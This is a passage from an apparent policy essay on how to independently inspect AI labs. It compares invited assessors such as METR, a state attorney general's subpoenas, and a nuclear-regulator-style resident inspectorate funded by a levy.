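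METR and Transluce are most independent of OpenAI financially, since neither took a fee, but OpenAI has most of the other powers over them. The attorney general is independent of OpenAI in almost every respect but has had trouble getting information. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is true, three invited researchers learned more about the agents' behaviour in six days than a state government did with subpoenas.

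Part of the reason is that OpenAI had little to fear from METR compared with Bonta. A company naturally shares more with an invited assessor that cannot fine it. So a regulator that replaced the invited assessors might learn less than they do, at least at first.

American nuclear regulation gives inspectors both access and independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The plant's owner has to give them office space and the same unfettered access as regular employees, but does not choose them or set their pay. The commission moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Altman promised nearly the same arrangement in September, but his company narrowed the terms two months later, which a power company cannot do.

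An AI inspectorate would be harder to staff than a nuclear one. Reactor designs change little in ten years, but AI inspectors would have to keep up with several new models a year. They would also be on government salaries while the labs tried to hire the best of them away. A government could instead choose assessors from groups such as METR and Apollo, pay them from a levy on all the labs, and give them a legal right of entry. The assessors would then need to satisfy the government rather than the lab, which would be an improvement only if the government wanted to be told about safety problems.
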